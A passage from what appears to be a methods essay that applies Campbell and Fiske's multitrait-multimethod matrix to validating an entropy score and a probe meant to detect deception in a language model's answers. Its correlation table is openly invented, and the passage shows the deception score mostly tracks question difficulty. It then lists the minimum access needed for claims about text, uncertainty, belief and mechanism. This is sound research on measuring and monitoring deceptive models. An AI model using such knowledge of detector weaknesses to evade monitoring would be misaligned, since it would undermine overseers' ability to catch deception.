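Campbell and Fiske designed their matrix to show whether a score reflects the property it is named after or the method used to measure it. The matrix requires at least two properties, each measured by at least two methods. Suppose researchers have 400 answers from one model and want to validate an entropy score for deception. They also compute an entropy score for the difficulty of each question, and train one probe for deception and another for difficulty. The numbers in this table are invented.

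| | Deception, entropy | Difficulty, entropy | Deception, probe | Difficulty, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deception, entropy** | (0.90) | | | |
| **Difficulty, entropy** | 0.70 | (0.90) | | |
| **Deception, probe** | 0.20 | 0.15 | (0.85) | |
| **Difficulty, probe** | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.25 | (0.85) |

The values in brackets are reliabilities, the correlations between two rounds of the same measurement. They are high, so random error can't explain the low values elsewhere.

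The two measures of deception correlate at 0.20. With 400 answers, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.10 to 0.29, so the correlation is statistically significant. A paper could report only this correlation and present it as evidence that entropy detects deception.

The rest of the table suggests otherwise. Campbell and Fiske require two measures of the same property to correlate more strongly than measures that differ in both property and method. Here the two measures of deception correlate at only 0.20, while the entropy score for deception correlates at 0.50 with the probe for difficulty. Campbell and Fiske also require a measure to correlate more strongly with another measure of the same property than with a measure of a different property that uses the same method. The entropy score for deception fails this test too, because it correlates at 0.70 with the entropy score for difficulty.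 The most likely explanation is that the model is less certain on hard questions and that the "deception" score mostly reflects this. If the researchers compare only answers of equal difficulty according to the probe, the correlation between the two measures of deception falls from 0.20 to 0.09.

Alternatively, the deception probe may be the faulty measure. To tell which measure is faulty, the researchers would need another method, such as known cases of lying or a judge that reads the answers. Measuring a third property, such as answer length, would let them apply Campbell and Fiske's last criterion, that the properties should be related in the same way whichever method one uses.

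Psychologists have rejected tests for this reason. In a 1936 study that Campbell and Fiske discuss, three parts of a social intelligence test correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, while each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the part of a general mental test that had a similar format. The results gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate ability. The method is still in use, and Marsh and colleagues describe an extended version.

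### The least access each claim needs

The table below lists the minimum access a researcher needs to support each of four kinds of claim. Even with that access, each claim still needs the tests described above.

Claims about a model's beliefs are the hardest to classify as requiring activations or not. A single finished text can't support them, but the model's answers to further questions can provide evidence, as the French translations did. Activations are needed when those answers might not reflect what the model has stored, as with the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found.

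| Kind of claim | Example | Least access needed | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the text | The answer is repetitive | The written text | Compare the score with human ratings of texts of equal length |
| About uncertainty | The model was unsure which answer to give | The model's own probabilities for the actual prompt, or many samples from it | Group answers by meaning and keep the temperature fixed |
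| About belief | The model took its statement to be false | Further questions to the same model, and its activations if its answers may hide the belief | Use new tasks that depend on the belief, and compare identical statements made with and without it |
| About mechanism | These three heads carry the answer | The activations and the ability to change them; for φ, the physical circuits | Swap activations between inputs and compare with random swaps |
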